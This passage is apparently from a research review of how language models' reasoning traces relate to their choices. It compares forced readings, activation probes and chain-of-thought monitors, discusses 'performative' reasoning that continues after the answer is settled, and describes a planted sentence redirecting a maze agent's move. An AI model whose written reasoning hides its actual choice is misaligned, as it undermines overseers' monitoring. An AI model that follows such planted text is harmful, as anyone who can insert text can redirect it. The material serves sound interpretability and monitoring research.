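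Okcu and colleagues wrote a larger set of 38 questions, including some about the positions of the agent, key, door and goal, but left the position questions out of their largest run. None of the 38 is about a planned route. Asking how many moves the goal is from each neighbouring cell would test more directly whether a switch follows a corrected plan.

The model's replies may also include information it didn't use when it chose its move. In three decisions, the agent tried to move into a wall even though the model, when asked, correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers chose these three because they were failures, so these cases show that this can happen but not how often.

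### Predicting a change for the worse

The reports are more useful for predicting when the preferred action will get worse than for explaining why it does. Okcu and colleagues took 5,283 prefixes at which the preferred action was optimal. In 347 of these (6.6%), it became suboptimal within the next three sentences. They trained a classifier to rank the prefixes by this risk.

A monitor would use such a ranking by flagging the prefixes at the top. Precision is the share of flagged prefixes that come before a deterioration, and recall is the share of deteriorations that the monitor catches. Flagging more prefixes raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision across recall levels. A perfect ranking scores 1, and in a large sample a random one scores the base rate, here 0.066.

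The first classifier used only the position in the trace, the current confidence and how much the action distribution had just changed. It scored 0.273 on runs it had not trained on. Adding the reports raised the score to 0.334, with a 95% interval of 0.014 to 0.123 for the improvement. At that level, about two in three warnings would still be false on average. The result was inconclusive for deteriorations in the next sentence.

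The reports help to predict deteriorations even though they rarely change at a switch. This may be because a report that is wrong or uncertain throughout a decision indicates a position that is difficult for the model, where its choice is more likely to get worse.

### Activations and text around a switch

The model's activations differ more clearly at switches than its reports do. Okcu and colleagues averaged the activations from one layer over each sentence, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the sentences into 12 groups without any information about the actions. About 4.6% of sentences contain a switch. Four of the groups were more common among these sentences than among the sentences that were assigned a switch when the researchers shuffled the switches within each decision.

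| Cluster | Any switch | Optimal to suboptimal | Suboptimal to optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.65 times | 2.07 times | 1.77 times |
| 10 | 1.64 times | 1.48 times | 1.59 times |
| 9 | 1.41 times | 1.45 times | 1.44 times |
| 5 | 1.33 times | 1.26 times | 1.35 times |

If a cluster corresponded to noticing a mistake, it should be more common when the choice improves than when it gets worse. The increases are similar in both cases, so the clusters seem to accompany revision in general.

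Part of the pattern may come from timing. Switches are most frequent early in the trace, and clusters 5 and 6 become rarer after the last switch. The switches and these clusters could be common early for separate reasons, and shuffling switches across the whole decision doesn't rule this out. The evidence for cluster 10 is better. It contains 14.0% of the sentences at the commitment point, compared with 5.9% of sentences at matched positions in the same decisions. It is unclear what cluster 10 represents, because the clusters match sentence types only weakly (0.131 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical).

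The model also seems to draw slightly more on its newest sentence when a switch occurs. Attention is the weight the model gives to each earlier token when processing the current one. In an exploratory comparison of 67 pairs, attention to the newest sentence was 0.08 percentage points higher per token at switches than at similar points without a switch. Attention to the grid and to earlier reasoning did not clearly differ.

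The content of the text changes much more. Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b classify 141,377 sentences by type, drawn from 1,004 decisions, then checked its labels against their own for 152 sentences.

| Type of sentence | Before the last switch | After it | Share of labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the grid | 68% | 29% | 73% |
| Working on the solution | 25% | 45% | 78% |
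| Concluding or answering | 1% | 12% | 91% |

The fourth type, checking earlier work, makes up the rest, but only 32% of those labels were right. The increase in conclusions, unlike the first two changes, was no larger than at the substitute positions described earlier, so it may only reflect that the trace is nearing its end.

The preference may keep changing while the model is still working out the map, then settle once the map is complete. This would also explain why the six reports change so little, since the model may identify which neighbouring cells are walls before it has worked out the rest of the grid.

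Words that suggest doubt are a poor sign that a switch is coming. In the maze, words about checking are 3.7 times as frequent after the last switch as before it. In question answering, Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "but" were about equally common before and after the largest jump in confidence.

### Intermediate guesses in answers to questions

Scalena and colleagues also studied the answers a model gives before it reaches its final one. For each trace, they set a confidence threshold halfway between the model's confidence before any reasoning and its confidence after all of it. They counted an answer as an intermediate guess if its confidence was above this threshold and it differed from the final answer. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, these guesses had an average probability of 0.69. Many traces had no intermediate guesses and went straight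 from low confidence to the final answer.

Traces with intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces without them. On the logic puzzles, the median length rose from 1,126 tokens with one guess to 7,034 with four. On the AIME 2025 problems, the researchers found no significant relationship between guesses and length. A longer trace offers more chances to record a guess, so the guesses may result from the length rather than cause it.

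The model tends to make the same guesses when it attempts a problem again. Scalena and colleagues measured the overlap between two traces by dividing the number of guesses they share by the number of distinct guesses across the two. If one trace contains the guesses 4 and 16, and another contains 4, 16 and 64, they share two of three values, so their overlap is 0.67. The median overlap on MATH-500 was 0.71. The guesses also came at similar relative positions, with a median standard deviation of 0.005 of the trace, compared with 0.011 when the researchers shuffled positions between problems.

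Scalena and colleagues describe these guesses as hypotheses that the model entertains and later revises. Some may instead be partial results that the suffix turns into answers. In an earlier example, the forced answer was 4 because the model had completed only two of four steps. Scalena and colleagues mention a similar case, in which gemma-4-26B-A4B-it gave 21 partway through a problem whose answer was 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. If 21 was a partial result, the change to 70 would be progress through the calculation rather than a revision of an earlier answer. Partial results would also recur in repeated attempts, because the same method produces the same numbers in the same order.

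This explanation fits the maze less well, because every option there is a complete move. But a forced move can still depend on an unfinished comparison of routes, so some switches may also reflect progress through that comparison.

### Types of success and failure

When a trace ends correctly, the correct answer may have been the most probable from the start or only at the end. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sort traces into eight types by when the correct answer leads and whether the model's actual answer is right. They use continuation sampling and study questions rather than actions. Each of the invented examples below gives the correct answer's probability at the start, middle and end of the trace. A single rival answer has the remaining probability.

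| Type | Probability of the correct answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable success | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | Right |
| Rescue | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | Right |
| Detour success | 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 | Right |
| Fragile success | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | Right |
| Never discovered | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | Wrong |
| Escape | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | Wrong |
| Failed rescue | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | Wrong |
| Stochastic miss | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | Wrong |

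In a fragile success or a stochastic miss, the model happens to give an answer that wasn't leading at the end. Models with similar accuracy can have very different mixtures of these types, so they may need different remedies. A model that never finds the correct answer may lack the necessary knowledge, while one with many escapes finds it and then switches to another answer.

Sampling noise can put a trace in the wrong category. Suppose the correct answer has a constant probability of 0.6 and its only rival has 0.4. With 16 continuations at each of 16 cuts, the correct answer would lead or tie at every cut in only about 9% of traces. Traces whose actual answer was correct would be labelled detour successes about 65% of the time, even though the probabilities never changed. Requiring a clear lead before counting a change would reduce these errors.

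Counting escapes and failed rescues doesn't show that further reasoning lowers accuracy, even though they look like evidence that the model reasoned for too long. As explained earlier, the average probability in continuation sampling stays the same along the trace, so decreases in the correct answer's probability in some traces are offset by increases in others.

### Reasoning past a correct answer

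In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to measure how often models abandon a correct answer. They cut each trace at its line breaks and looked for the first prefix at which the forced answer was correct. They call the text after that prefix verbose overthinking if the final answer is also correct, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong. Most of their tests use questions about images, but they also tested two models on text-only questions.

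| Model and test | Final answer correct | Correct at some cut | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The AIME percentages would fit samples of only 12 problems for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1, so they may rest on very few cases.

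The middle column is the accuracy of an ideal rule that stops at the first correct answer, which no real system could do without already knowing the answer. The column also includes lucky guesses. A model guessing among four options at ten independent cuts would be correct at least once 94% of the time, and Qwen3's GPQA traces average about 125 lines. Readings from the same trace aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but lucky guesses still inflate the number of correct answers that the model appears to abandon.

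Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation because harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (0.24) than on multiple-choice ones (0.11), where lucky guesses are more likely. This is reasonable evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation. But the two groups contain different questions, and the open-ended ones may have been harder.

The researchers also report that the chance that the model's answer is still correct drops to about 0.2 roughly 100 steps after its first correct answer. Traces that run this long are likely to be those in which the model was struggling, and some of their first correct answers will have been lucky, so the drop doesn't mean that 100 more steps would ruin most correct answers. Reasoning still helped overall, as Qwen3 answered 37.0% of the GPQA questions correctly without reasoning and 55.8% with its full reasoning.

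In the paper's tests, stopping each trace after five unchanged answers cut the average length by about half, but the reported rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the definition of harmful overthinking. Under that definition, final accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of traces that were correct at some cut. That sum rises from 76.6% to 82.7% with early stopping, although a shortened trace can't contain more correct cuts than the full one.

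To find out why models abandoned correct answers, Caldarella and colleagues had another model compare the last correct prefix with the complete trace in 4,842 cases from the image questions. Most cases involved misreading the image or faulty logic. Calculation errors were not the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. In one case, the model correctly counted six bricks, then wrongly wrote that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five. In another, it correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

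The brick example shows the kind of false belief that Okcu and colleagues looked for in the maze but rarely found when the preferred action changed. The krill example is closer to what they found, because the model's description stayed correct while its choice got worse.

Most deteriorations in the maze were also temporary. Improvements outnumbered deteriorations by 21, so at least 21 of the 46 decisions must have ended on an optimal move. Each of the other 25 can contain at most one deterioration that the model never reversed, so an optimal move regained the lead after at least 136 of the 161 deteriorations.

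## Whether text and activations show the same choice

A forced reading can strongly favour UP while the written reasoning is still comparing routes, so someone who reads only the text may think the choice is open. To measure this difference, researchers compare forced readings with two other predictions of the choice from the same prefix. One comes from a monitor, a second language model that reads the text, and the other comes from an activation probe.

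| Observer | What it uses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forced reading | The prompt, the prefix and the model's own computation | The suffix can turn a partial result into a choice |
| Monitor | The prompt and the prefix, as text | It may solve the problem itself, or wait for an explicit conclusion |
| Activation probe | Activations from the prompt and the prefix | It may detect a word the model is about to write |

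A model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens it has processed, so they contain no separate record of a choice. If a probe predicts the choice before a monitor does, the cause must be what the model computes from the text, how the researchers trained the probe, or how they instructed the monitor.

The forced reading and the probe also measure different things, because a probe trained on final choices estimates what the model will eventually choose. In the earlier example, the model had only partly compared two routes, so a forced reading of RIGHT and a probe prediction of UP could both be accurate.

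### Written conclusions in the maze

Okcu and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a monitor to compare forced readings with the text. They found a written conclusion in 753 of the 1,276 maze decisions. In 752 of these (99.87%), the preferred action settled before the written conclusion, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

Their definition places the conclusion late in the text. A sentence counts as the conclusion only if it states a conclusion or an answer, it names the action the model eventually takes, and no later sentence names a different action. For example, a model might write "So I should go UP", then "LEFT would take two more moves", then "The answer is UP". A reader could identify the choice from the first sentence, but the rule selects the last one because the second names LEFT.

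In nearly every decision, the preferred action would also settle by the time the model has written its conclusion, even if the model had no stable preference until then. Once the text contains "The answer is UP", a forced reading will almost always favour UP, because the model processes that sentence before it chooses. If no other move appears afterwards, the preference is unlikely to change again.

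The length of the lead is more informative, but its median is almost the same as the median number of tokens the model writes after its last switch across all decisions, which is 524. The two medians cover different sets of decisions, but their closeness suggests that most written conclusions come at the very end of the trace, so the lead mainly measures how long the model keeps writing after its preference settles.

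The model often names a possible move in its text before its preference settles. Okcu and colleagues also located the first mention of any action as a candidate move. They counted direction words that follow a verb of movement, for example, and excluded descriptions such as "to the left of the door" and negations such as "cannot go up". The median first mention came 0.30 of the way through the trace, before the median settling point of 0.49. The preference settled before the first mention in only 37.0% of decisions.

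The model may mention a move and later reject it, so a first mention doesn't count as a written choice. A careful reader would probably recognise the choice somewhere between the first mention and the written conclusion, which are far apart.

A strong preference can exist before the text names any move. At the 35,379 prefixes before the first mention, the eventual action's average probability rises from 0.35 early in the trace to 0.92 near the end. But the late prefixes come only from decisions in which the model named no move for most of the trace, so the rise partly reflects a change in which decisions contribute. The rule for detecting mentions also ignores coordinates. If the text gives the agent's position and the next cell on its route, a reader can work out the move without seeing a word such as UP. Running a monitor on the same prefixes would show how much of the preference a reader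 could infer.

### A monitor and a probe on exam questions

*Reasoning Theater*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Goodfire AI and Harvard, compares all three observers on multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall. The main models are DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers trained attention probes, which learn how to weight the tokens in a prefix and combine their activations into one prediction. They used MMLU-Redux prefixes of random length, with the model's final answer as the label. On held-out questions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe that used only the latest token reached 31.9%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The information therefore seems to be concentrated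 at particular tokens, and a probe that examines one position can easily miss it. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.2%, which suggests that the probe was not solving the questions itself.

The monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received the question, the options and the prefix, and predicted A, B, C, D or "N/A". It was instructed not to solve the question, to treat descriptions of the options as neutral, and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

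On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced readings were often correct from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers call the MMLU-Redux pattern performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer without revealing that it is already confident in one.

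To put a number on the gap, they fitted a smooth curve to each observer's accuracy and compared the slopes in steps of 5% of the trace. Let $P(x)$ be the accuracy of the probe and $M(x)$ that of the monitor at position $x$, which runs from 0 to 1. With $B$ steps, the measure is

$$G = \left|\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(P'(x_b) - M'(x_b)\right)\right|$$

The average slope over the whole trace is just the total rise. If the absolute value comes after the averaging, as written here, the formula therefore reduces to

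$$G \approx \left|\,[P(1) - P(0)] - [M(1) - M(0)]\,\right|$$

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.98 and the monitor's from 0.35 to 0.95. The rises are 0.18 and 0.60, so $G$ is 0.42.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced reading against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
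| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose gap on GPQA Diamond is still about half its gap on MMLU-Redux. A value of $G$ near zero also doesn't mean that the probe and the monitor agree, since $G$ would be zero if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout.

The monitor's instructions probably account for part of the gap. DeepSeek-R1 can answer many recall questions from the question alone. Gemini may be able to do so too, but it is instructed not to. A useful baseline would let Gemini answer each question before it sees any reasoning. If its answers matched DeepSeek-R1's final answers about as often as the early probe did, the probe's early success would mainly show that the questions were easy.

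### Larger and smaller models

The researchers repeated the MMLU-Redux comparison on four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Early predictions tended to be more accurate in larger models, although the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had similar curves.

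The smaller models also had a smaller early gap between probe and monitor, which fits the idea that a model needs its written reasoning more when it doesn't already know the answer. Yet the monitor caught up with the probe fastest on the full DeepSeek-R1, the largest model, even though the early gap there was widest. Most probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to find the answer, perhaps because their training was unstable, so the comparison between sizes is less certain.

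In those two models, forced readings became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the best probe did not. The researchers suggest that the forced answer may depend too heavily on whatever the model is calculating when its reasoning is cut off, which would be another case of the suffix turning unfinished work into an answer.

### What backtracking phrases track

Phrases such as "wait" or "I just realised" may reflect real uncertainty or just a habit of style. To test this, the researchers had Gemini label every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 traces met this condition.

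These confident traces had 0.020 labelled steps per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The phrases are about half as common when the probe is confident throughout, which is a weaker pattern than the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. Difficulty may explain part of the difference, since a hard question can cause both low confidence and more backtracking.

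The phrases were much less reliable at showing when a preference changed. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten-step window after a 20% shift in the probe's leading answer as in other ten-step windows. The pattern did not hold on GPQA Diamond, and the results for gpt-oss-120b were mixed. The results also varied substantially with the length of the window and the size of the shift. A monitor could therefore use frequent backtracking as a weak sign that a question is difficult, but not to find when a particular switch happened.

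### What an activation probe may be detecting

When a model is about to write "Paris", its activations must make "Paris" the likely next word. A probe for the final answer may pick up this signal even if the model is only listing Paris as one possibility.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on synthetic logic problems. They trained two probes of the same design at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name, and the other predicted the final answer.

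| Model | Next candidate named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (guessing: 23.4%) | 22.1% (guessing: 18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (guessing: 24.4%) | 24.0% (guessing: 19.2%) |

The activations therefore showed the next candidate clearly but barely showed the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe could not predict the final answer 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before. Researchers who took readings only just before the model wrote an answer could mistake a signal of the next word for a settled choice.

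The result doesn't refute *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on 467 MMLU questions, using a probe that could attend to the whole prefix, the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate. This setting is closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*, but it differs from the logic-problem experiment in model, task, probe and positions, so Han and colleagues can't tell which of these differences reversed the result.

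A probe can also read information from a model's activations before the model uses it to choose an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could read information about carried digits from the activations of models doing arithmetic, but the answer the models gave when asked directly usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning. A probe result therefore needs a forced reading beside it.

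### A decision that becomes visible late

*Why2Speak* uses probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B decides to speak or stay silent after reading part of a group conversation. The table shows the probes' AUROC (guessing scores 0.5) across 196 cases.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words in the conversation only | 0.631 |
| Activations before reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
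| Activations at the end of reasoning | 0.976 |

The probes did not clearly outperform a simple classifier of the conversation's text until the end. The score of 0.997 reported earlier, for a probe at the prompt, came from a version of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned to decide without reasoning. Without that fine-tuning, the model chose to speak in almost every case when reasoning was switched off. The difference between the late and early scores may therefore partly reflect the difference in training, since they come from two differently trained models.

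The late rise may reflect a late decision, or the probe may simply be detecting a conclusion that the model has already written by the end of its reasoning. *Why2Speak* warns about this. The researchers took no readings between the 75% point and the end, so they can't show whether the decision appeared first in the activations or in the text.

The type of probe may also matter. Each probe in *Why2Speak* was linear and used a single token, like the ones that performed barely above chance in *Reasoning Theater*. An attention probe might have found the decision earlier.

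The first half of the reasoning seems to move the model towards its eventual choice, even though the probes detected almost nothing at the halfway point. When the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway and forced a decision, it differed from the original in 27.7% of cases. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, the forced decision differed in 40.3%.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

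Usually, nobody knows whether a model had an answer before it began to reason. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked a 3-billion-parameter model to explain the solutions to 1,000 school maths problems as a tutor would. In one condition, they made the correct answer available from the start by including it in the prompt, and instructed the model to write as if deriving it from the problem.

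They then forced the model to answer from parts of each explanation. They did this twice for the explanations written with the answer key, once with the key still in the prompt and once without it.

| Explanation written with | Answer forced with | Correct with no explanation | Correct after 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Question only | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Question and key | Question and key | 99.8% | 99.7% |
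| Question and key | Question only | 11.6% | 12.6% |

The bottom two rows use the same explanations, so the early correct answers came from the key in the prompt, not from the text. A forced reading shows what the model can answer from its whole context, so an early correct answer may not depend on the prefix at all.

The explanations written with the key appeared to reveal almost nothing about the answer early on. When answers were forced from them without the key, the pattern of right and wrong answers across the five cuts was the same as with ordinary explanations in 493 of the 1,000 problems, and the median difference in the overall score was zero. This test doesn't measure whether a monitor could spot a difference in style.

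Shen and colleagues also supplied a wrong key, equal to the correct answer plus one. Accuracy of the final responses fell from 78.2% to 61.3%, and 272 responses ended with the wrong key. When the model was forced to answer 10% of the way through these explanations, with the key still visible, only 5.1% of its answers were correct. In at least 562 problems, therefore, the early forced answer was wrong and the final response was right. In many of these problems, the model probably copied the key at first and later replaced it with the answer it calculated.

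### Show, checking or a guess

An early forced preference may match the eventual choice for several reasons. The model may already have a firm choice and write reasoning that has no effect on it. It may have a provisional choice that it then checks. Or it may have only a weak leaning that happens to match the eventual choice.

| Explanation | If the model continues many times from the same prefix | If the early choice is wrong |
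|---|---|---|
| Reasoning for show | Nearly all runs keep the choice | The choice stays, even if the text exposes the mistake |
| Checking a provisional choice | Most runs keep the choice | The choice often changes when the text exposes the mistake |
| A guess | Many runs end in another choice | The choice often changes as the model works out the answer |

Guessing is the easiest to detect because comparing each reading with the one at the empty prefix reveals it, as with the initial preference for RIGHT in the maze. On MMLU-Redux, the average probe accuracy of 88.0% is far too high for random guessing, but the model could still be using a quick association that it would abandon after closer thought.

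Reasoning for show is much harder to distinguish from a successful check, because both leave the choice unchanged. One of the clearest examples in *Reasoning Theater* is a history question about the term "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% confidence to one answer as soon as the prompt ended, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. This looks like reasoning for show, but a person who is fairly sure of an answer might also go through the alternatives before committing.

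The 215 traces with steady high confidence can't resolve this, because the researchers selected only traces whose confidence never dropped below 90%. That excluded any trace in which a check overturned a confident answer. A more useful figure would be the share of all traces starting above 90% that later changed their answer.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case that some reasoning has no effect. They studied nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's activations and recorded whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two indicators agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the mismatches they counted, the estimated probability was already stable while the text continued.

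Li and colleagues also report that the answer never changed during these steps, but this adds little because they selected the steps for their lack of change. Their replacement test is more persuasive. When they substituted other text at steps of this kind, final accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, so much of the text had little effect on whether the model answered correctly.

Even this result is compatible with the reasoning being a check on the early choice. If a calculation is right, removing the check won't change the answer, so the informative cases are those in which the early choice is wrong. *Reasoning Theater* includes one such case, a question about Python. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was correct only for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The wrong-key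 experiment has many more cases in which reasoning replaced an early answer.

The dispute is partly about the word "performative". In a summary of *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers write that they don't mean to accuse models of deception, and that continuing to reason while confident may be rational if accuracy is the only goal. Training that rewards correct answers gives a model little incentive to announce its confidence early or to stop as soon as it has an answer.

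The lag in the maze is weaker evidence of reasoning for show than the history example, because a trace that describes walls and doors without naming a move doesn't imply that the choice is still open. To find reasoning for show there, researchers could take cases where the model settled on a suboptimal move and check whether the later text identifies a better route. If it often does and the preferred action still doesn't change, the model isn't using the text to check its choice.

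## What moves the choice when text or activations are edited

If UP leads early in a series of forced readings and the model eventually moves UP, the readings don't show that the early lead caused the final choice, because the map in the prompt could have produced both. Comparing two neighbouring readings does isolate the effect of the text between them, since nothing else differs, but it doesn't show which feature of that text mattered or whether any other sentence in the same place would have had the same effect.

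Researchers change one thing, either the text or the activations, and measure the model's preference again. Editing the text tests whether the choice depends on the words, while editing only the activations tests whether it depends on the model's internal state at a particular place. In the maze, text edits easily redirected the choice, but activation edits rarely did.

### Reasoning from a different decision

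Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one maze decision, A, with the beginning of the reasoning from another, B, that had ended in a different move. They made 396 of these pairs, cutting B's reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. B's reasoning no longer fits the grid in the prompt, because the agent may be in a different cell or hold the key in only one of the two decisions.

At all three cuts, the forced readings gave B's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for A's move. The prompt still had some influence. At the 90% cut, B's move led in 68.9% of the mismatched pairs, while the move from the reasoning led in 98.5% of control pairs whose prompt and reasoning matched. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the preferred action in only 5.8% of cases, and to the intended action in 1.0%.

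The result at the 10% cut is surprisingly strong. In ordinary traces, where the prompt and reasoning match, the eventual action has an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth. But a tenth of B's reasoning gave B's move a probability of about 0.60 or more under A's prompt. The model's initial preference for RIGHT may explain part of this. If many of the B decisions ended in RIGHT, that move would have started ahead even without the transplanted text. Averages over all four moves can't rule this out, but comparing each pair with a reading of A's prompt at the empty prefix would test for it.

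### One inserted sentence

Okcu and colleagues also tested a much smaller edit. They added a sentence to each of 240 prefixes, at most three from any one decision, claiming that the runner-up was the correct move. The sentence gave no reason beyond another look at the grid. They excluded cases where the runner-up was the eventual action, since the model was going to choose that move anyway.

| Probability of the eventual action before the edit | Cases | Inserted move took the lead |
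|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 81 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 40 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 40 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 40 | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from naming a move, not from adding words. A sentence supporting the preferred action raised that action's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

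A constant push on the logits would produce a similar fall in the success rate, so the fall alone doesn't show growing resistance. To take the lead, the runner-up's logit has to gain more than $\ln(p/q)$ on the leader's, where $p$ is the leader's probability and $q$ is the runner-up's. The required gain is 1.1 when the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, 3.5 when they are 0.96 and 0.03, and 7.6 when they are 0.999 and 0.0005. A sentence that always gave the runner-up a gain of 5 would change the leader in the first two cases but not in the third.

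Confident prefixes also tend to come later in the trace, where more reasoning precedes the inserted sentence. Adjusting for position weakened the rank correlation between confidence and success from −0.421 to −0.175. Confidence may therefore matter less than it appears to in the table.

These are all forced readings. If the model had kept reasoning, it might have checked the grid and rejected the claim. Sampling continuations from the edited prefixes would show how often it recovers. That rate matters more than the forced readings for an agent that can keep reasoning after someone plants a false sentence in its text.

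### Does the model copy the last move named?

The neutral sentence named no move, so it can't show whether the model accepted the claim or copied the last move in the text. Experiments in *The Last Word Often Wins* suggest that copying can have a strong effect. They used school maths problems with worked solutions in which every step was correct but the last line gave a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-3B repeated the wrong answer in 63% of 500 cases. When the last line was correct, the model answered correctly 97% of the time.

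The model could often work out the answer from the steps, but it usually followed the answer line when there was one. In a related test without an answer line, it solved 58% of the problems from the steps, compared with 6% from the question alone.

Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it was in the last line, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question. In the maze, the inserted sentence comes immediately before the answer-forcing suffix, where copying is most likely.

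Larger models were often less affected. Qwen3-14B followed the wrong line in 48% of cases, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in 30% and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. Size may not be the only factor, and training on reasoning did not obviously help, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed the wrong line in 98% of cases. The tests did not include gpt-oss-20b, and its size is a poor guide to how often it would follow the wrong line, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

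Copying probably doesn't explain all of the influence of text. In the maze, the median first mention of a candidate move comes 30% of the way through a trace, so most of the prefixes transplanted at the 10% cut would not have named one yet. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides clearer evidence from two-option questions. GPT-5 made small changes to a model's reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. These edits changed the model's answer in 10–78% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

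A similar control would work in the maze. The inserted sentence could give the coordinates of the next cell instead of naming a direction, or it could name the runner-up and reject it. If the model still chose the runner-up after reading that rejection, copying would be the likely cause.

### Altered numbers before and after commitment

Scalena and colleagues edited gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 problems to test whether reasoning after the commitment point still affects the answer. They placed the commitment point at the largest jump in confidence, raised or lowered a random share of the numbers by 1 to 5, and then forced an answer.

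| Numbers altered | Answer kept, altered before commitment | Answer kept, altered after commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions also differ in how much of the trace the model received. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the commitment point. When they altered the later numbers, they kept the whole trace, so the model could recover the answer from the original calculation up to that point or from any later restatement the edit missed. It had neither when the earlier numbers were altered. Part of the difference must therefore come from the missing text, although the experiment can't show how much.

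A simple calculation suggests that only a few numbers may have mattered. Suppose the answer survives only if $m$ particular numbers remain unchanged. When a share $r$ of all numbers is altered at random, the chance of survival is

$$(1-r)^m$$

With $m = 2$, this gives 64% and 25%, close to the observed 61% and 27%. One of the two numbers a trace depends on could be the answer itself, if the sentence at the commitment point states it. The pattern would then partly reflect copying from the end of the prefix. Traces probably vary in how many numbers they depend on, so the close fit doesn't establish this explanation.

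The right-hand column also shows that the later text can influence the answer. Altering half the numbers in that text changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though the earlier reasoning was intact. The original later text seems to have little effect because it agrees with an answer the model can already give. Scalena and colleagues call this later reasoning "epiphenomenal", but caution that it may serve purposes other than determining the forced answer.

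A fairer comparison would keep the whole trace in both conditions and alter equally many numbers in each. Leaving every statement of the final answer unchanged would also rule out copying as the cause of the difference.

### Editing activations in the maze

Okcu and colleagues then edited the model's activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the answer-forcing suffix, leaving the text unchanged. A classifier could predict decisiveness from the activations at those tokens with a rank correlation of 0.771. Some of that success came from information about the trace as a whole, since a baseline based on trace length reached 0.644 and one based on position reached 0.371.

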